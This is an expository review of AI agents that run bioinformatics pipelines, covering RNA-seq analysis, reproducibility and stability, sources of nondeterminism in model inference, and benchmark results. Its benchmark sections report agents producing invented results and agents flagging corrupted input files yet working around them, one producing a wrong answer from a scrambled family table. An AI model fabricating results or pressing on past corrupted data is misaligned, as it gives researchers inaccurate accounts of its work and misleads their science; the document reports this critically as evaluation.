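# AI agents that run scientific software pipelines: reproducibility, error propagation and validation

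## Pipelines, agents and the meanings of reproducibility

Bioinformatics is the analysis of biological data by computer, especially DNA and RNA sequences. Nearly every result in the field requires several programs, which researchers chain into a pipeline. Each step reads the output of an earlier step, until the raw data have become a table or a figure for a paper. For decades a person chose the programs, wrote the commands that join them and watched for problems. AI agents now do a growing part of this work. An agent is a large language model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and memory and sets limits on what it can do. The harness lets the model run a command, read the output and choose the next command.

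The idea of using agents to run scientific software is older than language models. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Streamline automated biomedical discoveries with agentic bioinformatics*, trace it to workshops in 2001 and 2002, where researchers explored software agents for linking biological databases. Many more systems exist now. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, mapped 109 agents and near-agents, and concluded that planning and running tools had advanced faster than the record-keeping and testing needed to rely on the output. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, write that building a pipeline has become easy and the bottleneck is now checking it.

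### RNA sequencing, from reads to pathways

Suppose a laboratory has tissue from five patients with a disease and from five healthy people, and wants to know which genes are more or less active in the patients. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene is a rough measure of its activity. The laboratory extracts the RNA from each sample, converts it into short DNA fragments and puts these through a sequencing machine, which produces tens of millions of reads per sample. Each read is a string of perhaps 100 letters copied from the end of one fragment. This method is bulk RNA sequencing, or RNA-seq ("bulk" because it pools all the cells in a sample).

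The reads arrive in FASTQ files. Each read takes up four lines: a name, the letters, a separator and a row of quality scores, one per letter. A score $Q$ encodes the error probability $p$ as $Q = -10\log_{10} p$, so a score of 30 means one chance in a thousand that the letter is wrong. On the common Illumina machines, the name line also records the machine, the run and the lane. A small table, the sample sheet, matches files to samples.

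The steps from there to a table of counts are well established. nf-core, a community project that maintains standard pipelines, documents every file in its RNA-seq pipeline, nf-core/rnaseq. The program fq lint tests whether each FASTQ file is well formed and halts the pipeline if it finds a fault. FastQC then summarises the quality scores, the letter composition and any leftover adapters (artificial sequences that the laboratory attached to the fragments). These are quality control (QC) steps, checks that find and remove faulty data, but a bad FastQC report does not stop the pipeline, so somebody has to read it. Trim Galore cuts off adapters and poor-quality ends and writes new FASTQ files.

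The next step is to work out which gene each read came from. STAR, an aligner, places the reads on a reference genome, allowing for gaps where cells have spliced segments out of their RNA, and writes the placements to a BAM file. Salmon uses that file to estimate how many reads belong to each transcript, or version of a gene's RNA, and writes the estimates for each sample to a file named quant.sf. (Salmon can also work directly from the FASTQ files, without the full alignment.) Both programs depend on reference data that somebody must choose: a genome release and an annotation, which lists where the genes are. Merging the ten quant.sf files gives the count table, with one row per gene and one column per sample.

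nf-core/rnaseq ends about there, and statistics takes over. The usual programs are DESeq2 and edgeR, which *Vibe Medicine* (2026), a survey of agents in biomedical research, still lists as the standard tools. Both fit a negative binomial model to the counts of each gene, in which

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

where $\mu$ is the expected count. The first term is the counting noise that would remain if all the people in a group were identical. The second, scaled by the gene's dispersion $\alpha$, covers the real differences between them. For gene $i$ in sample $j$ the expected count is

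$$\mu_{ij} = s_j \cdot 2^{\beta_{i0} + \beta_{i1}x_j}$$

with $s_j$ correcting for how deeply the machine sequenced that sample, and $x_j$ equal to 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people. The quantity of interest is $\beta_{i1}$, the log2 fold change. A value of 1 means that the gene is twice as active in patients. DESeq2's default test divides the estimate by its standard error and converts the ratio into a p-value. An analyst can add terms for age, sex or sequencing batch, and somebody has to decide whether to.

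Even if the disease changed nothing, about 1,000 of 20,000 genes would pass an unadjusted 5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore adjusts the p-values so that, on average, no more than 5% of the genes on the final list are false findings. Genes that pass after this adjustment are called "differentially expressed".

A list of 800 gene names is hard to interpret, so most studies add pathway enrichment. Curated databases such as the Gene Ontology and KEGG group genes by function. Over-representation analysis tests whether the significant genes include more members of a group than expected by chance. Gene set enrichment analysis instead ranks all the genes, for instance by fold change, and tests whether members of a group cluster towards one end of the ranking. Both methods produce a table of pathways, which is usually the basis for claims such as "immune signalling is more active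 in patients".

| Step | Typical program | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check reads | fq lint, FastQC | FASTQ | log, quality report |
| Trim | Trim Galore | FASTQ | trimmed FASTQ |
| Align | STAR | trimmed FASTQ, genome, annotation | BAM |
| Quantify | Salmon | BAM or FASTQ, transcript sequences | quant.sf, one per sample |
| Merge | tximport | quant.sf files | count table |
| Test | DESeq2, edgeR | count table, group of each sample | fold changes and adjusted p-values |
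| Enrichment | clusterProfiler, GSEApy | gene list or ranking, gene sets | table of pathways |

Later programs in this chain can run without checking whether earlier steps were done correctly. DESeq2 accepts any correctly shaped table of whole numbers, and an analyst can make several mistakes upstream that still produce one.

### Environments, containers and workflow engines

Each of these programs exists in many versions and depends on other software that also changes. A software environment is the set of programs and libraries, with their versions, that an analysis runs in. Tools such as Conda can rebuild an environment from a written list. A container packs a program, its environment and the necessary parts of an operating system into one file, which behaves the same way on a laptop and on a university cluster. Docker and Singularity are the usual container systems, and according to Seqera's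 *nf-core/rnaseq* page, the pipeline can run with either of them or with Conda.

A workflow engine is software that runs a written pipeline the same way each time and records the run. Nextflow, Snakemake and Galaxy are the best known in bioinformatics. The pipeline's developer declares what each step needs and produces. The engine uses these declarations to build a graph of dependencies, starts each step once its inputs exist, spreads the work over the available machines and keeps logs. One command then runs every step from sample sheet to count table. An engine can still, as Pham and Hy observe, correctly execute an inappropriate pipeline, because the developer and the user decide which steps are right for the question.

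### An agent at the same task

An agent can start with the same ten samples and a plain-English request to find the genes that differ between patients and controls and report the affected pathways. The model outputs text that contains a command. The harness executes the command and returns the printed output to the model, which receives it along with everything that came before and outputs the next command. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final report or hits a limit on time, money or length. One complete attempt is a run, and the log of all its actions, commands and messages is the trace.

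A sensible agent first lists the files, opens the sample sheet and checks whether the reads are paired. It then drafts a plan, which will probably look much like the table above. It also has to make the choices the request left open, many of which the researcher may never have considered. It must choose between STAR with Salmon and Salmon alone, and pick a genome release and annotation to download. It must set parameters such as the strandedness of the library (whether the laboratory's method preserved which DNA strand a read came from). A wrong strandedness setting can discard most of the counts without an error message. Later, the agent has to choose the terms in the statistical model, the significance threshold and the pathway database.

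Some of the commands fail when they run. Corpas and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which an agent looks for disease-causing variants in the DNA of a child and both parents. Partway through, the aligner rejected its index, a preprocessed copy of the reference genome, because the format was incompatible. The agent diagnosed the problem, rebuilt the index and resumed without help. They offer this as an illustration and report no success rates, but users of current agents will recognise the pattern. An agent can respond when a program fails with an error message and a non-zero exit code, but it gets no such signal when an analysis finishes with the patient and control labels swapped.

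Reviewers divide this loop slightly differently. Branda, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The next paradigm in bioinformatics*, name four components: planning, tool use, memory and reflection. Pham and Hy list six functions: planning, coordination between roles, tool execution, keeping state and a trace, self-repair, and verification with escalation to a human. Their list separates repair, which deals with a step that went wrong, from verification, which judges whether an output is good enough to pass on. An agent can be excellent at repair while doing hardly any verification. Pham and Hy also credit a system that contains a "critic" with self-evaluation only if the criticism changes the workflow or the output.

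### Assistants, engines and agents

Coding assistants, workflow engines and agents differ in who chooses the steps and who runs them. A coding assistant suggests a script, and a person runs it, looks at the output and decides what to do next. A workflow engine runs steps that a person has chosen, all of them in advance. An agent both chooses the steps and runs them. It may well use a workflow engine for part of the job, calling nf-core/rnaseq to get from reads to counts and writing its own code only for the statistics. The engine's guarantees then cover most of the computation, but not the statistical choices that shape the answer.

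Corpas and colleagues propose a test for telling an agent from an elaborate script. The tester keeps the input the same, alters an intermediate result, and checks whether the system changes course. If it doesn't, it was following a fixed specification. Their full definition also requires an agent to work within a library of validated operations instead of writing code freely. That seems too narrow, because it would exclude general coding agents, which many biologists use and which do well on biological tasks. Pham and Hy's definition includes both kinds of agent. It requires multistep control towards a goal, execution that keeps track of its own state, and some inspectable record of the support for the result.

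General coding agents have no biology built into them. Anthropic's Claude Code is a language model with access to a command line and a file system, and it runs STAR as it would any other program. It may need little else to do biomedical work well. According to a catalogue by Scripps AI Enablement, Claude Code with one of Anthropic's Opus models was the best published configuration on BiomniBench, a May 2026 benchmark whose task types come from 32,014 queries to a specialised biomedical agent. Anthropic also sells a version for researchers, which its *Claude Science beta* page describes as an app that runs analyses, searches databases and traces every step.

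The specialised agent behind those queries is Biomni, which began at Stanford in 2024. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its two parts in *Biomni*. The first is an environment with 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. To choose its contents, the team had a language model extract the tools and data used in 100 recent papers from each of 25 subject areas, and human experts then verified the tools. The second part is the agent itself, which retrieves the resources that look relevant to each request, writes a plan, carries out every step as Python, R or Bash code, and revises the plan as results come in. In the team's 2025 tests, a task took between 6 and 24 steps on average. *Science* published the work in 2026, and Technology Networks, a science news site, reported that more than 10,000 laboratories were already using a prototype. The makers have since founded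 a company, Phylo (2026), and launched a commercial version in February 2026.

Other systems give the model less room. AutoBA, from 2023, takes a data path, a description and a goal, proposes a plan, then generates code and repairs it when it crashes. CellAtria, from AstraZeneca, can start from a published paper, extract the details of the dataset, fetch the data and run them through a standard pipeline for single-cell RNA-seq. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) divides one kind of DNA analysis into 16 modules that the software can run and verify separately, under the control of an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run locally). Systems also differ in where they enter the pipeline. *BaseCamp* (2026) points out that AutoBA and CellAgent, a system for single-cell data, mostly start from a processed table, which in the RNA-seq example would be the count table. Whoever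 made the table has then already made the decisions about trimming, alignment and filtering.

AutoBA uses a single agent, with one model doing the planning, coding and checking. CellAgent is a multi-agent system that splits these jobs between a planner, an executor and an evaluator. Each is typically a language model with its own instructions, and they exchange messages and files. Zhou and colleagues consider single agents simpler and well suited to self-contained tasks, and multi-agent systems better for problems with many interlocking parts. This rule of thumb is plausible, but they base it on design arguments, not a head-to-head test. Pham and Hy think that showing several agents in a diagram proves little unless the system actually allocates tasks among them, shares state and hands work over in a form that someone can inspect.

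### Reproducibility, stability, robustness and replication

If the agent reports 800 differentially expressed genes, there are several ways to check whether the finding would come out again, and fields use conflicting terms for them. The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice, calls a result reproducible when the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, robust when different analyses of the same data agree, and replicable when the same analysis of different data gives a similar answer. In 2013, the Association for Computing Machinery introduced a definition that swapped "reproducible" and "replicable", and computer science, microbiology and immunology tend to follow it. In genomics, reproducibility can also mean that a tool gives consistent results when a laboratory sequences the same material twice, as in *Impact of sequencing read quality on whole-genome sequencing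 outcomes for foodborne pathogens*. The definitions below follow the Turing Way, with one addition that agents make necessary.

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. The RNA-seq study is reproducible if rerunning its scripts in the same containers on the same FASTQ files gives the same 800 genes.

Stability is how closely the results agree when an agent receives the same data and the same request several times. Researchers did not need this term for older pipelines, which were already written as code before anyone ran them. An agent turns a request in English into new code on each run, and Corpas and colleagues note that the code a general-purpose model writes varies from session to session.

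A result is robust if it holds when irrelevant details change, such as file names, or when defensible choices change, such as using edgeR instead of DESeq2.

Replication is testing the finding again with new data: ten more people, new tissue, new sequencing.

A result can have any of these properties and lack another. Suppose an agent writes a clean script in a container, and the script gives the same 800 genes every time. That result is reproducible. But given the same request the next day, the agent may pick another annotation, add a term for sex and report 650 genes, in which case the analysis is not stable. An agent might also reach the same list in ten out of ten runs but leave no usable script, so nobody else can reproduce what it did. Corpas and colleagues rate the reproducibility of agent-run exome analysis as "high" because the specification of each tool is fixed. They state that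 the rating is qualitative and not based on measurement. It seems to cover the tool once the agent has chosen it, and not whether the agent would choose the same tool again, which is a question of stability.

Stability does not guarantee robustness either. If an agent always uses the same defaults, its runs will agree with one another even where an equally defensible default would have changed the answer. The effect of such choices is fairly well known in RNA-seq. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, had 45 laboratories sequence and analyse identical reference samples, each by its own methods. The team scored the resulting lists of differentially expressed genes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For samples with subtle differences, the laboratories' scores ranged from 0.100 to 0.837. That spread reflects differences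 in both laboratory work and data analysis, so the team also ran 140 analysis pipelines on good data from 13 of the laboratories, combining two annotations, three aligners, eight quantification tools, six normalisation methods and five statistical tools. Every computational step was a source of variation.

Some choices matter much less than others, however. Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, compared three statistical tests from DESeq2 and edgeR on 18 large datasets. They measured agreement between two gene lists $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index,

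$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. (Two lists of 100 genes that share 50 score 0.33.) Across the three tests the average was 0.87, so with plenty of samples the gene list is quite robust to the choice of test.

The same study shows that this guarantees little about replication. Degen and Medo drew small groups at random from the large datasets, 100 for each dataset and group size, and treated each draw as a separate experiment. With three samples per condition, still a common size, the median Jaccard index between two such experiments was below 0.5 in every dataset except one, which came from very uniform yeast cultures. The method probably overstates replication somewhat, because the draws being compared share a laboratory and a protocol, which a new experiment would not.

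The small studies' main problem was missing genes, rather than reporting wrong ones. In 10 of the 18 datasets, once groups had more than five samples, over 90% of the genes that a typical small experiment reported also appeared in the analysis of the full data. But with fewer than seven samples per condition, the typical experiment found less than half of the genes identified in the full data, in every dataset except the yeast one. Two experiments can therefore each report true findings and still overlap poorly, because each detects a different subset of the genes. The study with five patients and five healthy people is small enough to have this problem, and no amount of care by an agent or a person at the later steps would fix it.

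There is also evidence from outside biology that a finding can have one of these properties and lack another. In 2026 the Center for Open Science reported on a programme that examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the claims tested for reproducibility reproduced precisely, and about half of those tested on new data replicated. Reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only modestly correlated. The rates may well differ in genomics, but the correlations should also be weak wherever reproducibility depends on saved code, robustness on analytical choices and replicability on samples.

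A wrong analysis can also be perfectly reproducible, and a well-known RNA-seq study comes close to being an example. The Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, compared gene activity across 13 tissues in humans and mice. It reported that samples grouped more by species than by tissue, so a mouse liver resembled a mouse lung more than it resembled a human liver. This result was surprising, and awkward for researchers who use mice to study human organs. *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data* (Gilad and Mizrahi-Man, 2015) reproduced the pattern from the same 26 samples by following the published approach, but its further analysis cast doubt on the finding.

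They then used the read names in the FASTQ files, which record the machine, run and lane, to work out which samples had been sequenced together. There were five batches, and only one contained both species, so any quirk of a particular batch would look like a difference between human and mouse. When Gilad and Mizrahi-Man adjusted for batch, the samples grouped mostly by tissue. They had also made several other changes, including to the normalisation and the set of genes, but only the batch adjustment had a drastic effect.

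Their reanalysis does not settle the biological question. Batch and species were so nearly the same variable that correcting for one can also remove real differences in the other, and no statistical method can fully separate them after the fact. The reanalysis does show that the original data could not support the original conclusion. A workflow engine would have reproduced the species pattern on every run, and an agent given the count table without the FASTQ files would have had no read names to examine.

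## Why repeated runs of an agent give different results

When an agent reports two different gene lists from the same ten RNA-seq samples, the difference comes partly from the language model and its servers, partly from the bioinformatics tools, and partly from the request, which leaves many choices open. Fixing the random seed or using a container removes some of these causes but not others.

### Random sampling and server arithmetic

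A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first calculates a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random from them. The setting $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model is about to name an aligner, and at a temperature of 1 it gives STAR a probability of 60% and HISAT2, a rival program, 40%. Two runs in five will then use HISAT2. At a temperature of 0.5 the share falls to about 31%, and at 0 the server always takes the top token, so every run should use STAR. Each token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, which is how one draw can change the rest of an analysis.

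A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the same seed and the same scores, a model outputs the same text. But the scores can shift slightly between identical requests, so neither a seed nor a temperature of 0 guarantees the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the scores shift.

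The root cause of the differences between runs is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token.

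According to Thinking Machines, the order of the additions varies because the number of requests in a batch varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and for speed it splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A user's token scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. Many engineers assumed the cause was that a graphics chip's many cores finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines disagrees, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same chip, gives identical bits every time, and the calculation of token scores normally has no step that depends on which core finishes first.

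The company measured the effect by running one prompt, a request for information about Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 on a large open-weight Qwen3 model. The runs produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, but then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. People who run an open-weight model themselves can choose to accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to do so.

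An agent's trace is usually much longer than 1,000 tokens, so there are more near-ties between candidate tokens that could be resolved differently on another run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answer. Batch size, GPU count and GPU version all affect the results.

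*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives a rough measure of this variation in a biomedical task. Its systems searched ten clinical notes for details that could identify patients. They did this five times at a temperature of 0, through a service with no seed setting. The standard deviation of the accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) across the five runs was 0.002 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each note once per run, and 0.018 for an agentic pipeline. The pipeline used an Opus model, so its extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

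Fixing the random seed makes runs repeatable when the user controls the seed and the task is short. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two open-weight models with fixed seeds made identical predictions in all three runs. The predictions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not support a seed, varied slightly. Seeds are less reliable with hosted models. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* reports that some providers' seed settings and "system fingerprints" (codes that identify the server's configuration) did not produce identical answers.

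### Updates to models, tools and databases

A provider can also change the model itself. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, which tested free chatbots, lists model updates, hidden system prompts, safety tuning and interface settings as factors that may change an answer from one date to the next. An agent's results can also change when its developers release a new version of the harness. Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model.

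Some variation comes from the scientific software rather than the language model. Gene set enrichment analysis usually estimates its p-values by random shuffling, and common methods for clustering single cells process the cells in a random order. A fixed seed makes both repeatable if the agent sets it in the code on every run. Variation from multithreading is harder to control. Salmon, for instance, can divide its work among threads that update shared estimates, so its counts may differ slightly from run to run. Published code for deep-learning tools may well also give different results on other hardware or with other software versions (Han, 2025).

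Containers fix package versions, but they fix only the database files stored in them. An agent that downloads the latest annotation during a run gets whatever is current that day. Galaxy Project's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (2026) describes how this can cause errors. The original study of a pathogenic yeast identified its key gene by the tag B9J08_001458, but a later version of the genome renumbered the tags. Dropping one zero from the old tag, the obvious way to guess the new one, leads to a different gene whose activity does not change.

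| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? | Does a container remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of the model's words | Only if the server supports seeds and the scores stay the same | No |
| Rounding on the model's server | No | No |
| Model updates and retirements | No | Only if it holds the model too |
| Random steps in tools | Yes, if the code sets the seed | No |
| Threads in tools | Not reliably | No |
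| Package versions | No | Yes |
| Reference data and databases | No | Only for files stored inside it |
| Analytic choices | No | No |

### Choices the request leaves open

Analytic choices turn small random differences between runs into large ones. A different token that adds a term for sex to the statistical model can change the gene list, whereas one that changes "Queens, New York" to "New York City" is harmless. Sampling determines which option a run takes, but more than one option exists because the request did not specify which to use.

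Repeated runs of an agent tend to follow similar steps but differ in the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 general tool-use tasks ten times each and scored the agreement between runs, with 1 as perfect. The sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments passed to those tools scored 0.69. In six runs of *scExtract*, a system that reads a paper on single-cell data and repeats its processing, the settings were very consistent when the paper stated them and varied mainly when it did not. The labels for cell types varied mainly for groups of cells with ambiguous markers.

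Narrowing an agent's options should make its results more consistent, and some evidence supports this. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that standardised the descriptions attached to 839 biomedical records. All three runs gave the same answer for 88.4% of fields when the agent had no access to standard vocabularies, and for 93.5% when it did. *MR-MAS* automates Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic variants to estimate whether one trait causes another. Over ten runs with each of four models, its scripts differed moderately in wording, but the estimated effects clustered tightly and the pattern of significant results did not change. The system does only one type of analysis, which probably explains much of this consistency.

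### BioAgent Bench

In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) repeated whole pipelines and compared the final results. Each of the benchmark's ten tasks has a short request, input files and, where available, reference data. One task is to identify the genes that a yeast switches on or off when it forms a biofilm. Another is to find the mutation behind cystic fibrosis in a large family, using real sequences to which the dataset's makers had added the mutation. To keep testing affordable, the team chose tasks that finish within four hours on 48 GB of memory, which favours small organisms and tidy files.

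The agents ran in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded each run by estimating how many of the necessary steps the agent had completed, based on the agent's folder tree and final table and the expected table. Its instructions prioritized completion over correctness. A completion rate of 100% therefore means that every step left the expected files and that a final table exists, but the table may still be wrong. Only four of the ten tasks have an answer that a grader can simply mark right or wrong.

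Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps in Codex CLI, 96% in Claude Code and 93% in OpenCode. Other models' results depended more on the harness. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, completed 97% in Codex CLI but 68% in OpenCode. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 completed 92.5% and GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model, completed 82.5%. All of these models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

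To test stability, the team ran one agent, GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI, four times on every task except two. The human exome task was too expensive to repeat, and the conference slides by Fa and colleagues list three runs for the cystic fibrosis task. The team measured agreement on names, such as genes or pathways, with the Jaccard index, which is the share of all distinct items in two lists that appear in both.

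With more than two runs, the index is usually averaged over all pairs. Suppose run 1 reports pathways A, B, C and D, run 2 reports A, B, C and E, and run 3 reports only A and F. Runs 1 and 2 share three of the five pathways they report between them, so their index is 0.6. Run 3 shares one of five with each of the other runs, so both of those pairs have an index of 0.2. The average is 0.33, even though all three runs found pathway A.

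For numbers, such as fold changes, the team used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when plotting one column against the other gives a perfect rising straight line and 0 when the columns have no linear relation. They calculated it only for items that every run reported, so it does not measure disagreement about which items belong in the table.

All results below are for GPT-5.2. The last three columns come from tests with altered inputs. The final column gives the change in completion rate, in percentage points, when the team padded the prompt.

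| Task | Jaccard | Pearson | Noticed corrupted file | Ignored decoy | Padded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript counts, simulated reads | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Cystic fibrosis mutation | 1.000 | – | no | yes | 0 |
| Differential expression, yeast | 0.978 | 0.995 | yes | yes | −100 |
| Viruses in a dolphin sample | 0.667 | 1.000 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Bacterial communities | 0.395 | 0.746 | yes | no | −100 |
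| Pathways in three Alzheimer's mouse models | 0.160 | 0.219 | no | yes | −12.5 |
| Single-cell response to exercise | 0.114 | 0.395 | yes | yes | −100 |
| Comparative genomics, four bacteria | 0.004 | – | no | no | −20 |
| Mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 0.000 | – | yes | yes | +75 |
| Variants in a human exome | – | – | yes | yes | −20 |

Fa and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 0.43 and a mean correlation of 0.73. The nine Jaccard values average 0.48, and counting the exome task as a zero gives the reported 0.43. Some tasks gave almost the same results in every run while others gave results with almost nothing in common, a difference that neither Jaccard average shows.

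The low scores probably exaggerate the disagreement between runs. In the comparative genomics task, the index compares free-text descriptions of gene clusters, so two wordings of the same function count as different items. In the single-cell task, it compares pairs of a cell type and a gene. The cell type is also free text, so "satellite cell" and "muscle stem cell" would not match even though they are the same thing. In the *E. coli* task, it compares positions in the genome, so the same mutation would have different coordinates if the runs used different reference sequences.

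Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. The agent received the transcript names in a file, so any run that lists them all will score 1.000. For transcripts, the correlation between the counts is the informative measure. Differential expression has both a high overlap and a correlation of 0.995, which is good evidence that the agent can run a standard comparison consistently.

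The team read the four logs of the transcript task and found that all the runs used Salmon in the same basic way. Two used the same options, one kept duplicate sequences when building the index, and one switched on two corrections for bias. The agent made these choices without instruction. They hardly mattered on simulated reads, but they could matter on real reads, where such biases exist.

### Corrupted files, decoys and padded prompts

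The same benchmark also tests robustness by making changes that should either leave the answer unaffected or make the agent stop. The researchers corrupted input files, added irrelevant decoy files, or padded the prompt with 808 to 1,877 words of unnecessary background. They read the traces of the corruption and decoy runs to see how the agent responded.

The agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks, but in several of those it carried on. In the *E. coli*, exome and bacterial community tasks, it flagged the bad file and then tried to work around it, typically by running another analysis or downloading fresh reference data. In the transcript task, it continued until a later program failed. Only in the single-cell task is it reported to have responded as intended, by identifying the problem and stopping. The cystic fibrosis run was the most worrying, because the agent produced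 a wrong result from a family table that was scrambled and contradicted the prompt.

The agent mistakenly used decoy data twice. In the comparative genomics analysis, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, which included data from an organism that did not belong. In the analysis of bacterial communities, it used a virus database. In both cases, it seems to have picked files hastily by name.

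Padding the prompt with irrelevant text cut the completion rate by 28 percentage points on average. In three tasks the agent restated the instructions several times and then stopped without producing anything of substance. However, each of these conditions had only one run per task, so some of the large losses may be due to chance. In the *E. coli* task, completion rose by 75 points with the padded prompt. Irrelevant text is unlikely to have helped that much, and it is more likely that the unpadded run happened to go badly. Fa and colleagues seem right to call these results suggestive.

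### Repeat tests on newer models

GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and later models may be more stable. The 2026 evidence on them is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, September 2026) tested six agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, three times each, on 16 tasks from published microscopy studies, using the studies' own results as ground truth. In 40% of agent-task combinations, scores differed by more than 0.2 between identical runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Variation between repeats was six times as large as variation between agents. When only the best of the three runs was counted, five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of each other, so the agents differed mainly in how often they failed. A user without the ground truth could not easily have picked the best run, because the time spent and a grader's rating of how well the agent had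 worked both barely predicted whether the answer was right.

*scBench-Long* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 21 long single-cell biology tasks, running each task three times. The agent had mixed results on six tasks, passing some runs and failing others. It passed two tasks in all three runs and failed the remaining 13 in all three. Repeating a run does not expose an error that recurs every time.

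*OmicsBench* (October 2026), by contrast, tested 12 models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 97 tasks and found that the three runs of a task "vary little from one another" in score. However, two runs can earn the same partial score with different mistakes, and the best average was only 0.57 when agents had a single pass. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on 20 laboratory protocols. The average was stable, but the results for individual protocols changed between runs. A stable benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that repeated runs on a laboratory's single dataset will agree.

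Runs usually agree when the signal is strong. The Galaxy Project gave one RNA-seq dataset to eight models, and every run that finished gave a similar estimate of the change in the key gene's expression. Claude Opus's estimate was slightly different because it used DESeq2's raw fold changes, without the optional step that shrinks uncertain ones. The gene's expression fell from about 46,000 normalised counts to a few hundred, which any defensible analysis would probably detect.

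Repeated runs disagree more often when results are near the threshold. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), a finance paper, isolates this mechanism by giving agents simulated data with a weak signal or none and asking them to decide whether an effect exists. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. With Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, all three runs agreed on only 15% of the datasets that contained a weak signal. Most genes in a small RNA-seq study are more like these simulated datasets than like the yeast gene.

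### Many analysts, one dataset

Human analysts also disagree when given the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees and red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. A third study, in finance, involved 164 teams and took about 27 person-years of work. The 45 laboratories that analysed identical RNA samples are only a partial equivalent in genomics, because they also did their own sequencing.

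Agents can analyze the same data many times at low cost. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models from 2025. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and a separate model read each full transcript and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The analyses that passed still disagreed, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis also differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to look for support.

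Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced differences between agents' results to their sources. They gave ten years of trading records for one fund to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6, and asked six questions about how trading in the fund had changed. The design followed the 164-team study, which asked similar questions. For the question about trading volume, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points per year. Almost all of this range arose because agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of about 5%. Within each group, the middle half covered 0.25 points or less.

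Having agents review each other's work did not narrow the range of results. Showing them the five top-rated reports did on most measures, but apparently because the agents imitated those reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Choices also differed by model. For market efficiency, every Opus agent chose one family of measure and 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another, so repeated runs of a single model would have hidden most of that disagreement.

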